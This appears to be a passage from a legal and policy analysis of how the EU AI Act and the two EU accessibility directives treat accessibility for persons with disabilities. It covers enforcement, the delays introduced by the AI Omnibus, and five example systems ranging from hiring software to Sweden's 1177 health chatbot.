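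Even a citation would only indirectly help a provider comply with Article 16(l). For high-risk AI, following the AI Act's own harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements of Section 2, which do not include Article 16(l). A provider would instead have to rely on the European Accessibility Act, under which compliance with that Act's standards can also count towards accessibility duties in other EU laws. This route seems sound, but no authority has yet had occasion to apply it to a high-risk AI system.

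### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty in most cases. They are the public bodies that check whether products comply with the law, and they can inspect a system, order corrections and take it off the market. Anyone can complain to them under Article 85, but they decide whether to investigate.

The Omnibus gave some of this work to the AI Office. It is now solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and certain systems of police forces and banks. If a large AI company sold a recruitment assistant built on its own model, the AI Office would therefore handle a complaint about its accessibility.

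A provider that breaches Article 16 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives these ceilings for most duties under the Act. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to companies somewhat above that size. Lawmakers set no reduced rate for point (l), so the maximum fine is the same for an inaccessible system as for one with poor human oversight.

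Authorities may not use these powers. Noori expects most of them to lack accessibility expertise at first, and urges disability organisations to press governments to put specialists on their teams. The lack of expertise is a serious weakness because the conformity assessment will produce no accessibility findings for an inspector to review. An authority without specialists would depend heavily on complaints, but a rejected job applicant may never learn which software the employer used or who made it.

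### The AI Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change Article 16(l). Its list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17, and the clause is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy. The Omnibus also lets the Commission relax some duties for AI in regulated products when other product laws offer equal protection. That power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to set aside the accessibility duty.

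The date from which Article 16 applies has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. EDF's October 2025 guide gave August 2027 as the original date for all high-risk systems, which was wrong for Annex III.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, one unit sold before that date covers later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch an inaccessible hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years, as long as it did not change the design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

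Lawmakers justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance more expensive. This is a fair reason for postponing the rules on data or accuracy, where companies were waiting for new AI standards, but it is less convincing for accessibility, because EN 301 549 had existed for years and both directives already applied in full. Lawmakers postponed the accessibility duty because it belongs to a chapter they postponed as a whole.

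In June 2026 the European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* objected that high-risk systems would keep influencing decisions about jobs, benefits and education without the protections the Act had promised. EDF also feared further rounds of "simplification".

EDF's other objection concerns equality bodies, the public institutions that combat discrimination. Under the original Article 77, they could demand documents about a high-risk system directly from the provider or deployer. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents for them if necessary. EDF warned that an overstretched authority might delay or filter these requests, and that discrimination experts would have to get their evidence through staff trained in product safety. The European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions shared this concern.

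The amended article addresses part of the criticism. The authority must respond without undue delay, both sides must assist each other, and equality bodies keep any right to documents that they have under other laws, as EDF acknowledged. But they lose the right under the AI Act to ask companies directly for documents, and those with no equivalent power in national law are worse off. The loss may be smaller for accessibility cases than for discrimination cases, because providers don't have to cover accessibility in their technical documentation.

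## Five kinds of AI system tested against the final law

Since 2021, EDF has argued its case using the examples of hiring software, self-driving cars and smart homes and, more recently, chatbots and a Swedish health service. The AI Act treats them very differently, and the two accessibility directives cover only some of them.

### Video interviews for jobs

In an automated video interview, a candidate records answers to set questions and software scores them for the employer. A blind candidate may be unable to start if the record button has no label for the screen reader. A deaf candidate may face spoken questions without captions. The scoring can also be an obstacle. In its 2021 position paper, the European Disability Forum named HireVue as an example of interview systems that discriminate heavily against persons with disabilities. Noori cites a 2018 study by Irene Rogan Shaffer in which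 emotion recognition software mistook the facial grammar of sign language for negative emotions such as aggression.

Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so AI systems that score job candidates are high-risk. The exception for narrow or preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring candidates is profiling. Article 16(l) therefore applies from 2 December 2027. If the wide reading is right, the provider must make both the candidate's screen and the recruiter's dashboard accessible. If the narrow reading is right, a provider that sells only to private employers does not have this duty, because a job applicant is not a consumer buying something online.

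The Web Accessibility Directive covers the recruitment sites of public employers such as cities, and its exemption for third-party content does not apply if the employer pays for the interview software. On the narrow reading, the same software might have to be accessible when a city hires a clerk but not when a supermarket does.

Even on the wide reading, an accessible interface does not make the scoring fair. Other parts of the Act address fairness. Providers must check their data for bias, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions from faces or voices in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban may rule out the crudest interview tools. Under the EU's AI Omnibus, employers as well as developers may process sensitive data, such as health data, where this is strictly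 necessary to detect bias. The new rule does not require employers to check for bias, but it helps those who do, because they can hardly tell whether a tool marks down disabled candidates without knowing which candidates are disabled.

The position paper also points out that a website can detect a screen reader and so reveal a disability that a candidate wanted to keep private from the employer. Article 16(l) does not address this, so candidates would have to rely on data protection law.

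### The controls of a self-driving car

EDF's example is a passenger who cannot use the interface for overseeing the car. A blind person travelling alone, for instance, might miss a touchscreen prompt to choose where to stop after a fault.

The software that steers and brakes a car is a safety component and therefore high-risk, but cars are in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, the only provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products are Article 6(1), on classification, Article 60a, on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112. Three further articles, on test environments, can apply in some cases. Article 16 is not among them, so neither reading of its point (l) helps the passenger. The accessibility duty will therefore not cover cars from 2 August 2028, even though Cobalt lists vehicles alongside medical devices among the products for which the high-risk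 rules start on that date.

The EU AI Act affects cars indirectly. Its *Article 109* adds a paragraph to the EU's vehicle safety regulation that requires the Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, a law firm's copy of the closing articles, contains the same instruction for tractors. The accessibility duty is in Section 3, so the Commission can leave it out. The Commission could still address part of the problem through the human oversight requirement in Section 2, since a passenger must be able to perceive warnings to oversee the car.

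EDF staff told the European AI & Society Fund about a kind of failure that Section 2 does cover. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian professor of inclusive design, took part in a simulated test of models that guide self-driving cars. She has a friend who uses a wheelchair and habitually pulls it backwards across the road. In the simulation, the model failed to recognise the friend as a pedestrian and ran her over, and after training on more traffic data it did so with greater certainty. One simulation is weak evidence about cars on the road today, but Section 2 covers data quality and accuracy, so the Commission has to consider them when it writes the vehicle rules. The AI Act therefore gives some indirect protection to disabled pedestrians but almost none to disabled passengers who cannot use the controls.

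The directives do little for the passenger either. The European Accessibility Act excludes built-in terminals, and its transport rules cover only air, bus, rail and water travel. If a company offers driverless taxis through an app, the app probably counts as online shopping and has to be accessible. A blind customer could then order the car without help but be unable to operate it once inside.

### Smart homes and voice assistants

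EDF sees both benefits and dangers in smart homes. In the same interview, its staff praise voice assistants that let people control lights, televisions and washing machines. But an appliance may show its settings only on a flat touch panel, and an assistant may not understand someone with a speech impairment. EDF and its partners noted in their 2022 paper that such technology would normally count as "non-high-risk".

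That is still usually correct. AI in a household product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or itself a regulated product, and product law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Union narrowed both conditions in the Omnibus. AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience no longer counts as a safety component. Outside assessment no longer counts if it only addresses risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This affects wireless speakers and appliances, which come under the EU's radio equipment law.

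AI remains a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. A system that cuts off the gas when it detects a leak would probably meet that test. But if a hob's AI shows its heat warning only on a display, a blind cook could be burned even when the AI works perfectly. The exception therefore does not cover the danger that EDF described.

The AI Act's ban on exploiting people's disabilities doesn't fill the gap because, according to Noori, an inaccessible or badly designed interface does not count as exploitation.

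The European Accessibility Act covers television equipment and an assistant built into a phone's operating system, but not washing machines, ovens, thermostats or lamps. Smart speakers are a borderline case. The directive covers consumer devices with interactive computing capability that people use for electronic communications or to access audiovisual media. A speaker with a screen for video calls plausibly qualifies, but one that only plays music and switches on lights probably doesn't.

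Apps that control appliances are another weak point. The phone must support a screen reader, but neither directive requires a washing machine manufacturer to label the buttons in its app. Where the European Accessibility Act applies, it accepts a keyboard as an alternative to speech, which is little use to someone who can neither speak clearly nor use their hands.

### Chatbots and image descriptions

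A general chatbot can be hard to use if the screen reader does not announce a new answer or starts reading it while the text is still changing. A blind person can also photograph a medicine packet and have an image-description tool read out the dose. But language models sometimes invent facts, and a blind person alone at home may have no way to check the answer against the packet.

Neither kind of tool is high-risk in ordinary use, so Article 16(l) does not apply, and the AI Act requires only the notice about AI to be accessible. ChatGPT may not have to give even that notice, because Article 50 waives it where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably attentive person, as it usually is with ChatGPT.

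Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also reduce systemic risks, which Noori takes to include bias against persons with disabilities. Reducing that bias could improve what a chatbot writes about disabled people, but it would not make the chat window work with a screen reader.

Whether the European Accessibility Act fills the gap depends on its definition of e-commerce. The directive defines this as a service provided at a distance, through websites or mobile services, at a consumer's individual request and "with a view to concluding a consumer contract". A company that sells chatbot subscriptions online therefore has to make its sign-up and payment pages accessible. It is less clear whether the conversations with the chatbot must be accessible, since they take place after the customer has signed the contract and deliver what the customer bought. On the more natural reading,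 the directive does not cover them, although it would cover a chatbot that sells goods within the conversation. Free chatbots are even harder to classify, because it is debatable whether accepting the terms of use amounts to a consumer contract.

Noori's example of an airline shows that the duty to make a chatbot accessible can depend on who offers it. An airline can build a customer service chatbot on a general-purpose model and add its flight schedules and prices. The European Accessibility Act covers airlines' websites and apps, so that chatbot has to be accessible. The model's developer may have no such duty for the chatbot it offers under its own name. A very small company that offers image descriptions as a service would be exempt in any case.

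### The chatbot of Sweden's 1177 health line

Sweden's public health advice line, 1177, offers a digital service called 1177 Direkt. Ramstedt Stadin and Cajander interviewed 29 nurses about it for *Registered Nurses’ Work Environment Associated with Auto-Anamnesis, Auto-Triage, and Online Chat*. The paper describes a medical system that takes a patient's history automatically, sorts patients by urgency (triage) and includes an online chat.

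Noori writes that researchers from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm found the chatbot unusable for people "with different kinds of disabilities", and cites a 2023 report in Swedish by Marika Jonsson and others. The group's journal article, *A collaborative approach to the evaluation of cognitive accessibility*, supports a narrower finding. Jonsson, Gustavsson and colleagues examined a public healthcare chatbot that checks symptoms and assesses how urgently a patient needs care and at what level. Seven people with cognitive impairments, four representatives of the product's owner and five researchers looked for barriers in it together in workshops. They then held another workshop to suggest improvements, and the researchers interviewed two healthcare system specialists together.

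The results fell into five themes. The design raised expectations that the chatbot did not meet, the language was difficult, and the layout was hard to follow and sometimes misleading. The chatbot also provoked negative emotions and was untrustworthy.

Seven participants are enough to find serious barriers but not to estimate how many patients encounter them. The article is about cognitive accessibility, so it doesn't show that blind or deaf patients could not use the chatbot. Noori warns that patients who rely on the chatbot might not get timely and accurate care. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, and none of the five themes is about patients receiving the wrong level of care. Other patients also find parts of the service confusing. According to Jönköping University's *Digital healthcare places high demands on both patients and staff* (2025), patients valued the platform's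 accessibility, probably meaning that it made care easier to reach, but many did not know when staff were online or when to expect a reply.

The Web Accessibility Directive already applies, because Swedish regions are public bodies. A public website must have a feedback mechanism through which users can report problems or ask for content in an accessible format (Jonsson, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2025, *How have public healthcare providers in Sweden conformed*). This is slow for someone who feels ill and needs advice the same evening.

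The larger problem is that a chatbot can meet the directive's standard while using difficult language. The directive requires content to be "understandable", but the version of EN 301 549 cited for it adopts the international web accessibility guidelines only up to their middle level, AA, and the criterion on reading level belongs to the strictest level, AAA. Under the European Accessibility Act, banks' information for consumers may not exceed upper-intermediate language (level B2), but EU law sets no similar limit for a chatbot asking about chest pain.

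The AI Act applies only if 1177 Direkt is an AI system, meaning that it operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce an output. A chatbot that merely takes patients through a decision tree written by clinicians probably does not qualify. If 1177 Direkt does qualify, it could be high-risk in three ways:

- Annex III lists triage systems for emergency patients. 1177 is not the emergency number, but a tool that decides whether to send someone to an emergency department comes close.
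- Annex III also covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, including healthcare. This would fit if the chatbot's result determined whether a patient got an appointment.
- Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment.

Noori treats health triage as high-risk without discussing these distinctions, but the conclusion is probably right for any AI-based version. Article 16(l) would then apply even on the narrow reading, since EU accessibility law already covers a public health website. Mainly, this would make the software's supplier responsible as well as the region, by August 2030 at the latest. But the supplier would probably work to the same standard, so the duty might not make the language any easier.

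### Is risk to the public a poor guide?

| System | Class under the AI Act | Does Article 16(l) apply? | What the directives cover | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video interviews | High-risk | Yes, but its effect is disputed | Public employers' sites | Private employers, on the narrow reading; unfair scoring |
| Self-driving car | High-risk, under separate vehicle rules | No | Probably the booking app | Controls inside the car |
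| Smart home | Usually not high-risk | Usually not | Phones, computers, television equipment | Most appliances and their apps |
| Chatbots and image descriptions | Usually transparency duties at most | No | Sign-up and payment pages | Probably the conversation; wrong descriptions |
| 1177 chatbot | Probably high-risk, if it is AI | Probably, by August 2030 | The public website and app | Difficult language |

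In October 2025, Noori argued that the accessibility duty should also have covered general-purpose and low-risk AI, because many tools disabled people use fall into these categories, including personal assistants, speech generators, image describers and voice-controlled devices. Noori also repeated EDF's old argument that a system that poses a low or medium risk to most people can pose a high risk to persons with disabilities.

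Three of the five examples do little to support the first reason. Lawmakers classified hiring software and self-driving cars as high-risk, and 1177 Direkt probably belongs in that class if it is AI. The gaps come from an ambiguous clause, a separate set of vehicle laws and a standard that largely ignores difficult language, so a better measure of risk would not have closed them. *AI Act and disability-centred policy*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, has a similar weakness. It argues that AI policies describe risks to the general population and typically ignore some serious risks to disabled people, but its examples include police and job-screening systems, many of which the Act treats as high-risk.

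Smart homes and image descriptions support EDF's case much better. When a voice assistant fails, someone who cannot reach the light switch may be left in the dark. The Omnibus classes this kind of function as "convenience", which is accurate for most users but wrong for those who depend on it. Noori's second reason is therefore the stronger one, because it is based on how much people rely on a tool and does not require evidence of accidents.

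An accessibility duty at every level of risk would have helped with the appliance controls and the chat window, but it would not have stopped an image describer from misreading a medicine packet. Such errors call for accuracy requirements, which the Act imposes only on high-risk systems.
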